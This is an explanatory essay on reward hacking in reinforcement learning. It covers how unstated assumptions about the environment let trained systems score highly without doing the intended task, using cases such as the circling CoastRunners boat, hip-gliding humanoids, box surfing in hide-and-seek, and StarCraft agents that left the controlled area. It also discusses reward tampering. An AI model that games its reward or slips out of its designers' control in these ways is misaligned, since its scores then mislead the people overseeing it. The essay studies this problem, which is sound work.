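# Unstated assumptions about the environment in reward functions, and how capable systems exploit them

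## What does a reward function take for granted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The score comes from a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does or brings about. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and, in recent years, large language models. They pick a reward function expecting that a system that scores highly will also have done what they wanted.

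A reward function produces the intended behavior only if certain facts about the world hold. The facts that nobody writes into the function are called implicit assumptions. For example, a reward for moving forward produces a walking robot only if the robot stays on its feet, has no faster way to travel than walking, and has a position sensor that is still accurate. When such an assumption fails, a system can get a high score without doing the job, which researchers call *reward hacking* or specification gaming.

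### Reinforcement learning in one example

Suppose a designer trains a four-legged robot to walk in a physics simulator. The robot's *state* at any moment consists of the angles of its joints, the tilt and position of its body, and the speed of each part. Its *action* is a set of forces from its motors, which the simulator uses with the current state to compute the next one. When chance affects the outcome, such as whether a foot slips, *transition probabilities* give the likelihood of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

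The robot's *environment* is everything it acts on, including the floor, the simulator's code, the instruments that measure the robot's speed and the computer that runs the simulation. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

After every step the reward function produces a number, and the *return* is the total of those numbers over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

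G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Because chance affects the outcome, training aims for a high *expected* return, the average over many runs. The learning algorithm tries actions, finds which ones led to high returns, and shifts the policy towards them. It doesn't need to know beforehand how the environment works. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for policymakers, consider this the method's great strength, but they warn that a policy can be optimal for the environment as the designer specified it and still fit badly with the purpose and structure of the real domain.

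For the walking robot, an obvious reward is forward speed, which is the change in the body's position x during a time step divided by the step's duration. If we add up this reward over a run without discounting, the intermediate positions cancel, and the total is proportional to the last position minus the first. The return therefore measures only how far one tracked point has moved along one axis. The designer assumed that rewarding this movement would also produce the intended use of the legs, gait and posture, although the return includes none of them.

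Sometimes the designer can write down the real goal. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives chess as a case where the reward can be exact, with 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for everything else. Even that depends on the pieces moving only by legal moves. For most tasks no such formula exists, so the designer uses a *proxy reward*, a function that stands in for the *intended objective*. Gilbert and colleagues mention another proxy for a robot that is learning to run, a reward for every second in which it does not fall over. If that were the only reward, the robot could get all of it by standing still.

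### What makes something an implicit assumption

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, formalises the problem. The designer's real preferences over outcomes are a function r\*. The agent (the system that acts) instead maximises a proxy r̂ that only approximates r\*. The environment, ρ, takes a policy π and returns a probability for each outcome.

Let A be a condition on the environment or on the system's capabilities. A is an implicit assumption of the proxy reward r̂ if A does not appear in r̂ and two conditions hold. When A is true, any policy that maximises the expected value of r̂ leads to an acceptable result under r\*. When A is false, such a policy may lead to an unacceptable result.

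The definition uses "may" because a false assumption does not guarantee failure. A robot on slippery ground might stay upright, but the designer no longer has the original reason to expect it. The definition also concerns policies that fully maximise the proxy. Actual training stops short of that, so an assumption can be false for years before any system exploits it.

The definition is useful only when A is something the designer was relying on, or would have agreed to if asked. Without this restriction, one could always blame the world instead of the reward, because nearly any reward, however foolish, would work in some world.

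Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent has two routes to a goal, and the designer wants to maximize its chance of getting there without bumping into anything. On the rough route, the agent always bumps into something once and then reaches the goal. On the clean route, it slips with probability p and stays in a bad state for ever, but otherwise reaches the goal without a bump. The clean route is the right choice for any p below 1, since the rough route always involves a bump and so never succeeds.

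Now the designer has to say this with rewards. She gives +1 for the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with γ at 0.8. Counting from the first step after the choice, the rough route is worth 0.8 − r. The clean route is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, because a penalty of r at every step for ever adds up, after discounting, to r/(1 − 0.8), or 5r. The clean route comes out ahead when

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

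If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 produces the behaviour she wants. If p is 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no positive penalty will work. A sufficiently negative one would, but it would reward the agent for bumping into things. A designer who had settled on r = 1 would get the right choice as long as p stayed below about 0.17. That limit is her condition A expressed as a number, and p appears nowhere in her reward function. Littman and colleagues concede that the example is a bit contrived, but report the same effect in larger and more natural problems.

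### The same reward in two environments

The reward function was the same at a slip probability of 0.1 as at 0.3. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued more generally that alignment, in the sense of a fit between what a system does and what people want, is "a property of a reward function in an environment." *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (Turner, 2019) describes a reward that counts the blue pixels in an agent's camera image. If the agent can put a solid blue picture in front of its own camera, it earns more by doing that forever than by going to look at blue objects, as one might expect it to do. Whether it can do so is a fact about the environment and can't be learned from the reward function. A commenter on the post suggested that a reward for seeing blue might work very well for getting a robot to gather the blue blocks in a room, but only until the robot has a brush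 and some blue paint.

Both cases are thought experiments, but something similar happened in 2016, when researchers trained an agent on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there. It never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, says that under the same scoring rule the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon. This is a judgement, not the result of a rerun on an altered course, but it is hard to disagree with.

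Turner limited his argument to an agent that plans far ahead, cannot observe the whole world at once, and receives reward for what it currently observes. He noted that if the agent can observe everything, a theorem guarantees that some reward function makes a desirable policy the only optimal one, assuming the environment has finitely many states and no randomness. But the theorem guarantees a suitable reward function only for a given environment, and that function may not suit another.

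He has also since withdrawn part of the post. He no longer thinks of reward functions as specifying goals, and now describes reward as a signal that shapes a network during training. I think the point about environments still holds, because which behaviour gets reinforced still depends on what the environment rewards.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes how designers ordinarily come to rely on one environment without noticing. The full set of environments is too large to test, so a designer takes a handful and adjusts the reward until the robot behaves well in them. Whatever those environments have in common becomes part of condition A, and the same reward later leads to bad behaviour in a new environment. The designer imagined in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) never considers that her robot might meet lava, so her reward leaves it out, and the robot drives straight into it.

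Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) disagrees with Turner mostly over what the word "misalignment" means. It treats misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, which an examiner could in principle assess without studying the system's surroundings. Harm counts as misalignment only if it comes from the system or its training in a way that the system could in principle have predicted. By this definition, a chatbot that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake but is not misaligned.

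The distinction between accidents and reward hacking is worth keeping because an implicit assumption can lead to either. Suppose a robot trained in a simulator without ice falls over when it meets ice outdoors. That is an accident, but if a robot trains on ice and learns to slide on its belly because sliding covers more ground, it is hacking its reward.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from an entirely correct reward, a separate problem called goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that gets reward if and only if it collects a coin, but learns to go to the end of the level, which had nearly the same result during training.

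### Three kinds of assumption behind "move forward"

The walking robot's reward depends on assumptions about how the world behaves (the environment ρ), which options exist (the set of policies the system could carry out), and what the terms refer to (the link between the numbers that go into r̂ and what they are meant to measure).

The designer makes assumptions about how the world behaves, expecting, for example, that the robot will not tip over, or at least that tipping over will earn less than walking. Whether this is true depends on gravity, friction and the strength of the motors. Simulated robots have fallen or flipped over and continued to collect reward.

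*Which options exist.* The designer also expects the robot to stay above ground. With ordinary legs and a solid floor, that assumption is true and harmless. But a hypothetical robot on soft soil with limbs strong enough to dig could earn the same reward by tunneling forward. The blue paint likewise gave the robot with the blocks a new way to earn its reward. These assumptions are hard to check because an option the environment rules out looks the same during testing as one the system hasn't found yet.

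A reward function assumes that its terms refer to what the designer means by them. The program, however, represents "position", "forward" and "robot" as a coordinate, an axis and a list of body parts. The meaning of "forward" caused a minor problem in one walking-robot project, which lists circling among the faults it had to fix. Its undated *Design Notes* explain that if the reward depends only on speed along the robot's own front-to-back axis, the robot can walk in a circle indefinitely at a steady forward speed without getting anywhere, because the axis turns with it. The project added a penalty for turning.

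The examples for "position" and "robot" are hypothetical. A robot might feed its position sensor a false reading, or throw a detached leg down the track if the tracked point is on that leg. Turner's camera agent is another example. Many states of the world produce the same image, so a reward computed from images cannot distinguish a real blue object from a picture of one.

Some cases fit more than one category. A robot that throws itself forward and lands on its face is exploiting gravity, but it is also using an option the designer forgot about. It doesn't matter much which category it goes in.

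### How DeepMind divided the problem

*Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), divides the subject somewhat differently. It lists three problems that anyone trying to prevent reward hacking has to solve: capturing the human idea of the task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain (or building agents that correct them), and avoiding reward tampering.

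It is difficult to capture a task in a reward function. In one experiment with toy bricks, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red brick on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it when the bottom face of the red brick was high off the floor. The arm turned the red brick upside down instead. A fuller description would have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, but it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

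Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a mistaken assumption about the domain with a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid, exploiting a flaw in the simulator's physics. They argue that the same problem can occur outside simulators, because the underlying cause was the designer's simplified picture of how things work. The agent found a place where that picture was wrong. As a hypothetical example, they describe a system that manages road traffic, whose designers assume the routing software has no security holes. A clever enough agent might find one.

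Reward tampering means raising the score by changing the reward function, its inputs or the process that computes it. Krakovna and colleagues describe this, too, as a broken assumption: that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task.

So the three problems overlap. Even the brick example can be described as a wrong assumption about the environment, since "a high bottom face means a stacked brick" would have been a good rule in a world where bricks could not turn over. A reward that captured the task perfectly would not remove the other two problems, because a machine within the system's reach would still have to compute it from measurements that can be wrong. The division is most useful as a guide to repairs. Dharna and colleagues observe that one sort of failure usually sends the designer back to revise the reward, while another calls for changes to the environment,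 to fix bugs or to enforce constraints that had been left implicit, though they call the boundary between the two fuzzy.

Krakovna and colleagues add that designers need not have made the false assumptions deliberately, and that these are more likely "details that simply never occurred to the designer." This is an informed opinion, not the result of a survey of designers. The boat race fits it only partly. The researchers who trained that agent later wrote that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they could state the assumption, at least after the boat had violated it. But they had not thought about where the targets were.

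## What happens when a robot is rewarded only for moving forward?

Forward speed alone is an unusual reward for a walking robot. Researchers who train walkers in simulation often start with a standard set of robots from Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's free software library, which uses the MuJoCo physics engine to compute how the robots move. Two of the three robots described below earn extra reward for staying up, and their run ends early if they fall. For these two, the code makes explicit the assumption that the robot stays on its feet.

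### The reward in the standard walkers

The Humanoid has a torso, two legs, two arms and 17 joint torques to control. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page gives its reward for each time step, which with the default settings comes to

reward = 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost.

Here v is forward speed in meters per second, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques. The 5 is a "healthy" bonus, which the robot gets as long as the center of its torso is between 1.0 and 2.0 meters above the ground. The center starts at about 1.4 meters. If it leaves that range, the episode (one run from start to finish) ends at once. Otherwise the episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds. The torque term is the control cost, which discourages wild movement, and the contact cost is a small penalty for large contact forces.

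The other two robots move only in a vertical plane. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes a single leg with a torso on top, and its *Half Cheetah* page describes a runner with one front leg and one back leg.

| Default setting | Humanoid | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy bonus per step | 5 | 1 | none |
| Forward term | 1.25 × speed | 1 × speed | 1 × speed |
| Control cost | 0.1 × ‖a‖² | 0.001 × ‖a‖² | 0.1 × ‖a‖² |
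| Allowed torso height | 1.0 to 2.0 m | above 0.7 m | any |
| Allowed torso tilt | any | under 0.2 radians (about 11°) either way | any |
| What a fall does | ends the episode | ends the episode | nothing |

The Humanoid's bonus is large. The robot would have to run at 4 meters per second to earn as much from speed as it gets for keeping its torso up. Leaving aside the costs and any discounting, a robot that stands still for the whole episode collects 5,000 points. A robot that walks at speed v and falls after a fraction f of the episode does better only if

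f × (5 + 1.25v) > 5.

At 1 meter per second, the robot has to stay up for more than 80 percent of the episode. So with the bonus, it loses a lot of reward by falling, but it can also earn a decent reward by standing still. Gilbert and colleagues' reward for not falling over had the same weakness.

The bonus also stops the robot from gaining by falling early. Without it, a robot that thrashed about without moving forward would lose points on every step because of the control cost, and it could lose fewer by falling and ending the episode.

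Before version 5 of the Humanoid and Hopper environments, a bug gave the robot the bonus on every step, even when it was unhealthy. By default, an episode ends at the first unhealthy step, so the bug can't have added more than one bonus per episode.

The height limit is itself a proxy. It depends only on the height of the center of the Humanoid's torso, so a robot that somehow did a handstand with its torso at 1.2 meters would count as healthy. The right limits also vary with the robot's body. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users to set the range according to the robot's height, and its example for a four-legged machine has limits of 0.48 and 0.68 meters. That machine would count as unhealthy from the start under the Humanoid's limits.

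### Other ways to deal with a fall

A designer can also penalize bad posture. The Hopper's reward in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) includes terms for height and torso angle, so a low position reduces it. A penalty is less strict than a limit that ends the episode. If crouching or crawling made a robot fast enough, the extra reward for speed could outweigh the penalty, whereas a robot can earn nothing more once the episode has ended.

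*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) comes closest to rewarding a robot only for moving forward. It set the healthy bonus, control cost and contact cost to zero for the Ant, another of the standard MuJoCo robots, so that the reward depended only on the change in the Ant's x-position. It also loosened the rule for ending an episode so that the Ant could recover from a fall. The episode ended only if the Ant had been upside down, meaning tilted more than 2.7 radians (about 155 degrees), for a full second. The experiment therefore still had a rule about posture, but it was in the environment rather than the reward.

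*When to Ask for Help* (2022) took a harsher view of a robot on its back. It labeled a half-cheetah that had tipped over by more than 120 degrees as being in an irreversible state, and the simulator set the robot upright only when it requested a reset. The label may be accurate for that robot with that training, but it is still an assumption about what the robot can do, and it might not hold for a robot with different legs.

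In *Direct then Diffuse* (2021), researchers trained Walker2d, a two-legged robot, to practice a range of skills before they gave it a destination. The usual version of the task rewards the robot if it has passed a position of 1 on the x-axis and is standing up. The researchers moved the line to 4 and dropped the requirement to stand. They noticed that the robot might then reach the goal without standing, for example by crawling. They explained that it had no incentive to stay on its feet, since the practice phase had only rewarded skills that could be told apart. They didn't count the crawling as a failure because they had wanted a robot that got to the right place.

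### The humanoid that moved on its hips

Dharna and colleagues explain that ending the episode when the robot falls saves computing time and makes learning more stable, benefits that have little to do with how the robot ought to look. Suppose a robot walks perfectly for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes for the rest of the episode, running up penalties for the energy it uses. The learning algorithm evaluates each action by the reward that follows it, so those penalties count against the ten seconds of good walking. If the episode ends at the fall, the algorithm can reinforce the good steps.

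Batra and colleagues told Dharna's team that they had removed the Humanoid's height limit to see what it would do. Their algorithm, Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence, collects many different gaits rather than looking for the fastest one. It builds on novelty search, a method that rewards a system for doing something it has not done before. To tell the gaits apart, they measured the proportion of time each foot was in contact with the ground, from 0 for a foot that never touched it to 1 for a foot that never left it.

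The researchers thought some foot-contact scores, such as 0, were impossible because a walker needs its feet to hold itself up and push off. But without the height limit, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to drive itself forward with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its score for each foot was close to 0. The researchers compared the movement to gliding along the ground.

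Their reasoning had been nearly right for the standard environment, where a humanoid has to keep its torso at least a meter above the ground and has few ways of doing so without its feet. Their belief had depended on this height limit, which they had just removed.

The assumption here was that a robot needs its feet on the ground to move forward. Restoring the height limit would exclude the gait, but Batra and colleagues were looking for unusual gaits, so there was nothing to fix. The experiment shows that a humanoid in this simulator can travel on its hips and that a learning system can find out how. Because the search was for unusual gaits, the experiment doesn't show that a system rewarded only for speed would choose its hips over running.

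### The six-legged robot on its back

A similar gait had turned up years earlier. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after it lost a leg or a motor. They used a simulator to build a catalogue of gaits in advance for a damaged robot to choose from. They described each gait by six numbers, the share of time each leg spent on the ground. Each number could take five values between 0 and 1, which makes 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations.

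An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites searched for the fastest gait for each combination. It began by storing random gaits in the catalogue, each under its combination. It then repeatedly picked a stored gait, made a random change to a copy, and tested the result. It kept the new gait if its combination had no gait yet or only a slower one. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on one computer, the catalogue held roughly 13,000 gaits.

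The team had been certain that the combination in which all six feet are on the ground 0 percent of the time would stay empty, but it didn't. The video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' firsthand stories about evolving programs and simulated creatures.

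The researchers ignored the first few tenths of a second of each simulation to measure the settled gait rather than the starting position. The robot could therefore start on its feet, flip over, and still score zero.

The robot was rewarded for speed, and the assumption that failed was the same one Batra and colleagues would later make about the humanoid. Lehman and colleagues published the elbow-walking story in 2018, so the assumption was already known to have failed on a different body. They class the gait as a valid solution and don't mention a fix. As with the humanoid, the search was designed to find gaits of every kind. This gait was the fastest the algorithm found with all six feet off the ground, but it may not have been fast compared with the others.

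Neither team saw this coming, even though both knew their robots well and had reason to think about foot contact in particular, since they had chosen it as their measure. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the habit of overestimating how predictable something was once it has happened.

### The creatures that fell over

Work that Karl Sims published in 1994 provides better evidence about a reward for speed alone. Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies made of connected blocks and a small neural network that moved the joints. The bodies and networks evolved together. On land, a creature's score was its average speed over the ground during a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, and Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motions.

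Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and then fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which kept them moving forward for longer.

A rough calculation shows why growing tall raised the score. If a stiff creature of height h, with its weight spread evenly, topples over without its foot slipping, its middle lands h/2 further along. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of h/20, so a creature twice as tall scores twice as well, and neither needs a working limb. A robot with a fixed body can gain only about half its height from one fall, but the bodies of Sims's creatures were not fixed, so they could score higher by growing taller.

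Sims had assumed that a creature could reach a high speed only by propelling itself, which would have been true if the creatures had started out lying flat. He fixed the problem by delaying the scoring in each simulation so that tall creatures would collapse before it began. The scoring formula stayed the same, and the creatures went on to evolve other ways of getting around.

Krcah later used a different simulation platform to breed creatures that jump, and changed the formula with less success. At first a creature's score was the greatest height that its center of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, which a motionless tower could not raise. Some very tall creatures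 now scored almost ten times better. Each had a long thin pole with a head made of a few large blocks. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung its foot, the block being scored, into the air.

Both of Krcah's formulas would have been reasonable for an animal that already had a sensible body. The first relied on the creature starting low, and the second relied on its lowest part rising only when the whole creature rose.

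### The soft robots that sank into the ground

Cheney and colleagues evolved the shapes of soft robots made of small cells, and a group of these robots gained speed by sinking slightly into the floor of their simulator. This is the closest case in these accounts to the hypothetical digger in the previous section. They include no robot that tunneled forward.

A simulator advances in small time steps and calculates the forces at each one. To save computing time, this one based the length of the time step on a robot's number of cells, using shorter time steps for robots with many cells because it treated them as less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator used long time steps for them. During a long time step, the lowest cells could pass through the surface of the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed the cells back up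 to correct the error. This push supplied energy that the robots had not spent, and they used it to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

The researchers had assumed that the ground was solid. It was, or nearly so, for robots with many cells, so testing only those robots would not have revealed the problem. To fix this, the researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

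The robots stayed at the surface and got their energy from an error in the simulator, so this isn't digging. But the example shows that a body that evolves later can break the assumption that "the robot stays above ground," even if every body the designer tried satisfied it.

### Can an unexpected gait be a good one?

Several of these researchers were pleased with what they found, with good reason. Lehman and colleagues classify Sims's falling creatures as a case of a badly specified score and the elbow-walking robot as a valid solution, although nobody had intended either. Sims wanted creatures that could keep going, and one that has fallen over usually can't. Cully and colleagues wanted a range of gaits for emergencies.

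In tests on a physical robot, the undamaged robot reached a median speed of 0.32 meters per second using gaits from a catalogue, compared with 0.24 for a standard hand-designed gait. With one leg missing, the standard gait reached about 0.04, while the robot could find gaits in the catalogue that reached 0.21. Across four kinds of damage, it typically needed about a minute and eight trials to find a gait that worked.

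For a robot missing its middle left leg, the researchers found many of the successful gaits among those that used that leg least. On an intact robot, these gaits would have looked like pointless limps. A designer who kept only the gaits that looked right might have discarded the ones the damaged robot needed. The same argument for keeping odd gaits applies to walking upside down, although these results concern only limping.

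An odd solution can also beat the expected one when nothing is broken. Lehman and colleagues describe work in which Watson and Ficici evolved controllers for small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors. In a well-known design for such robots, the robot drives towards a light and turns slightly to either side to stay on course. Some of the evolved robots backed into the light, and others spun in loops that brought them closer and closer. The spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at high motor speeds, where the well-known design could not adjust quickly enough. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

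Dharna and colleagues make a similar case against the height limit. They argue that the resets that make learning easier also rule out other solutions that work. A robot that is reset whenever it falls cannot learn what it could do from the ground, including how to get up. The researchers who loosened the rule for the Ant did so to let it recover.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether a surprise is welcome depends on what the experiment is for. A loophole is a good sign to someone testing whether a learning algorithm can find behavior that scores highly, but a problem for someone who needs the robot to do a job. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and concede that they have no objective way to tell one from the other.

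All these gaits score highly, so the reward can't be used to judge between them. Some are still easy to judge. The soft robots' drifting depends on a simulator error, so it would fail on real ground. A fall obeys the laws of physics, but it only works once. The humanoid's gliding is harder to judge, because someone would have to build the robot to find out whether it works on a real floor. The elbow walk could be what a robot with six broken feet needs to get home, but it would be no use if the robot had a camera mounted on its back.

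## Which other assumptions have learning systems broken?

The walking robots and simulated creatures exploited assumptions about bodies, floors and gravity. Rewards also depend on assumptions about what an object is, how a game's rules work, who is in control and who is watching. The examples below range from an object in a robot's hand to the reward function itself.

### The brick that nobody lifted

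In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. An untrained arm moves at random and rarely stacks the bricks, so it learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate stages. In the published version, the arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it.

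The program counted the brick as lifted if it was at least 3 centimeters above the table, which the researchers wrote "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick." That may be true of the published version. But while they were still designing the rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick and collected the reward for grasping without picking it up. The researchers blamed "the wrong reference point on the brick," which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face.

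Popov and colleagues encountered two similar problems. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held the brick but never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it started earning the stacking reward.

With the published values, flipping the brick would have earned at most 37.5 points, even if the brick had counted as lifted for all 150 steps, whereas arms that stacked reliably averaged more than 100. If the earlier values were similar, the highest-scoring policy was still the one the researchers wanted, and the arm presumably learned to flip the brick because that was easier to discover. A broken assumption can therefore lead training to a bad policy even when the intended policy would score highest.

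### Points that never ran out

The boat that circled a lagoon in the game CoastRunners exploited the assumption that hitting targets meant making progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets but no direct reward for getting around the course.

For a player who is trying to finish, the targets measure progress fairly well, since hitting more of them usually means covering more of the course. But the targets reappear. Suppose the course has 30 targets of equal value, and the three in the lagoon come back every 10 seconds (the 30 and the 10 are invented). A boat that completes the course hits 30 targets. A boat that stays in the lagoon matches that total after 100 seconds and keeps scoring for as long as the game lasts.

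The real boat timed its circles to hit the targets just as they reappeared, and it outscored human players even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, and anyone who looked only at the score would have thought the boat was an excellent racer.

A similar mistake turned up in a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) gave each unit in a small army its own learning agent. The game's built-in AI, a set of hand-written rules, controlled the opposing army. The standard reward counts damage and kills, with a bonus for winning the battle.

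The Protoss, one of the races in the game, have units with shields that can recharge when nobody is damaging them. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents fighting the Protoss passed up chances to kill these units, and instead repeatedly let their shields recover and then damaged the shields again. The designers had assumed that more damage would bring the army closer to winning, which isn't true when shields recharge.

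### Hide-and-seek without walls

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The agents could move boxes, ramps and some of the walls, and lock them in place. The hiders earned 1 point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost 1 whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. The hiders got a head start, during which the seekers could not move and nobody scored.

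This reward is hard to fault and is more or less the rule of the children's game. The mistaken assumptions were about the playground. An early version had no edges, and hiders used their head start to grab a piece of wall and run away with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, while the technology site Packt Hub reported that hiders learned to run away only in rare cases. Both may be right, if few teams learned to do this and those that did always won. The researchers put walls around the playground and added a penalty for going too far outside it.

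After that, the two teams took turns finding new strategies. Hiders built forts out of boxes, seekers used ramps to get over the walls, and hiders began locking the ramps. Then some seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box and rode it to the hiders' fort.

This "box surfing" worked because agents in the simulator move by applying a force to their own bodies, whether or not they are touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could hold on to it and push itself along, taking the box with it. In the real world, this would be like standing in a cart and making it roll by pushing on its handle. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had predicted hiding, chasing and fort-building, but not box surfing.

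The hiders also exploited the simulator. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the game, so the seekers could not use it. The researchers had assumed that walls were solid, much as Cheney and colleagues had assumed that the ground under their soft robots was solid.

The team stopped the endless running but listed box surfing as the fifth of six stages in the agents' progress. In the sixth, the hiders learned to defend against it.

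The endless running shows why Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between flawed rewards and flawed environments fuzzy. They say this behavior could easily have gone in either group. They put it with the flawed environments because the researchers changed both the reward and the playground to fix it.

### The army that let someone else fight

The StarCraft benchmark also offers a simpler reward of 1 for winning a battle and −1 for losing it, under which agents gain nothing by damaging a shield twice. But Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues about a different problem in the first experiments that rewarded only the result.

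The rewards were going up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers checked, they found that the agents had learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them. Once the agents left, the game's built-in AI took over their army and fought the battle. The researchers had assumed that the agents were controlling the army whenever it won.

A rough calculation shows why this would help untrained agents. If an army wins with probability p, its average reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Untrained agents that lose nearly every battle average about −1. The built-in AI also controls the enemy, so if the two armies are equally strong, an army handed over to it should win about half the time and average about 0. Untrained agents can therefore raise their average reward by about 1 just by leaving. Handing over would lower the reward of agents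 that could already beat the built-in AI, but they would first have to learn how to fight.

The researchers fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues therefore classify the problem as a flawed environment. They add that it would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving. The same behavior can therefore get either label, depending on how the researchers fix it.

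### The monsters that stopped shooting

In the next case, the training environment was itself a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, wanted to train an agent for a scenario from the shooting game Doom without using the real game. In the scenario, monsters across the room throw fireballs at the player. The reward was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100.

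They first recorded an agent moving at random. One network learned to compress each image from the game into a short list of numbers. A second network, their *world model*, learned to predict the next list and whether the agent would die, given the agent's action and what had happened so far. They trained a small controller to survive inside the world model instead of the game, then tested it in the real Doom.

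Survival time is a reasonable reward in both the real environment and the world model, as long as the model's monsters behave like the real ones. In the first experiments they did not, and the controller learned to move in ways that, in some runs, kept the monsters from throwing any fireballs. When a fireball started to form, the agent's movements extinguished it.

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a world model is only approximate and tends to be wrong in situations unlike those in its training data. A controller trained to maximize its score can end up in those situations. Their controller also received the world model's internal state as input, which they compare to giving a player access to all the memory of the game engine.

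To fix this, they made the world model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction, and they trained controllers at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the world model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
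| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with almost perfect scores in the world model did no better in the real game than an agent acting at random, which survived for 210 steps.

*World Models* (2018), another account of the experiment, reports that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters fail to shoot no matter what the agent does, because the network never predicts the less common outcome in which a fireball forms. The first row therefore doesn't measure the fireball trick, since the controller had nothing to exploit or learn from. Nobody could tell from the training scores alone whether a controller had tricked the world model or had never met a fireball. The test in the real game showed that neither kind of controller had learned to play.

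More randomness made it harder for the controller to find movements that reliably put out fireballs. At a temperature of 1.15, it survived longer in the real game than in the world model, although its results varied a lot from run to run. At 1.30, the world model was harder still, and the controller did worse in the real game than it had at 1.15.

### The oscillator that was a radio

The exploits so far all took place in software, but Dharna and colleagues also retell an experiment with real electronics, which Bird and Layzell published in 2002. Bird and Layzell wanted an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that turns a supply of power into a regular wave. Engineers usually rely on capacitors to set the wave's frequency, but Bird and Layzell left them out to see whether the algorithm could find another way. The algorithm could connect transistors in different arrangements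 on a board of programmable switches.

A circuit scored points for producing any signal, for oscillating at close to 25,000 cycles per second, and for keeping that frequency steady. The points for producing any signal were meant to give the algorithm somewhere to start. Each measurement lasted two milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency.

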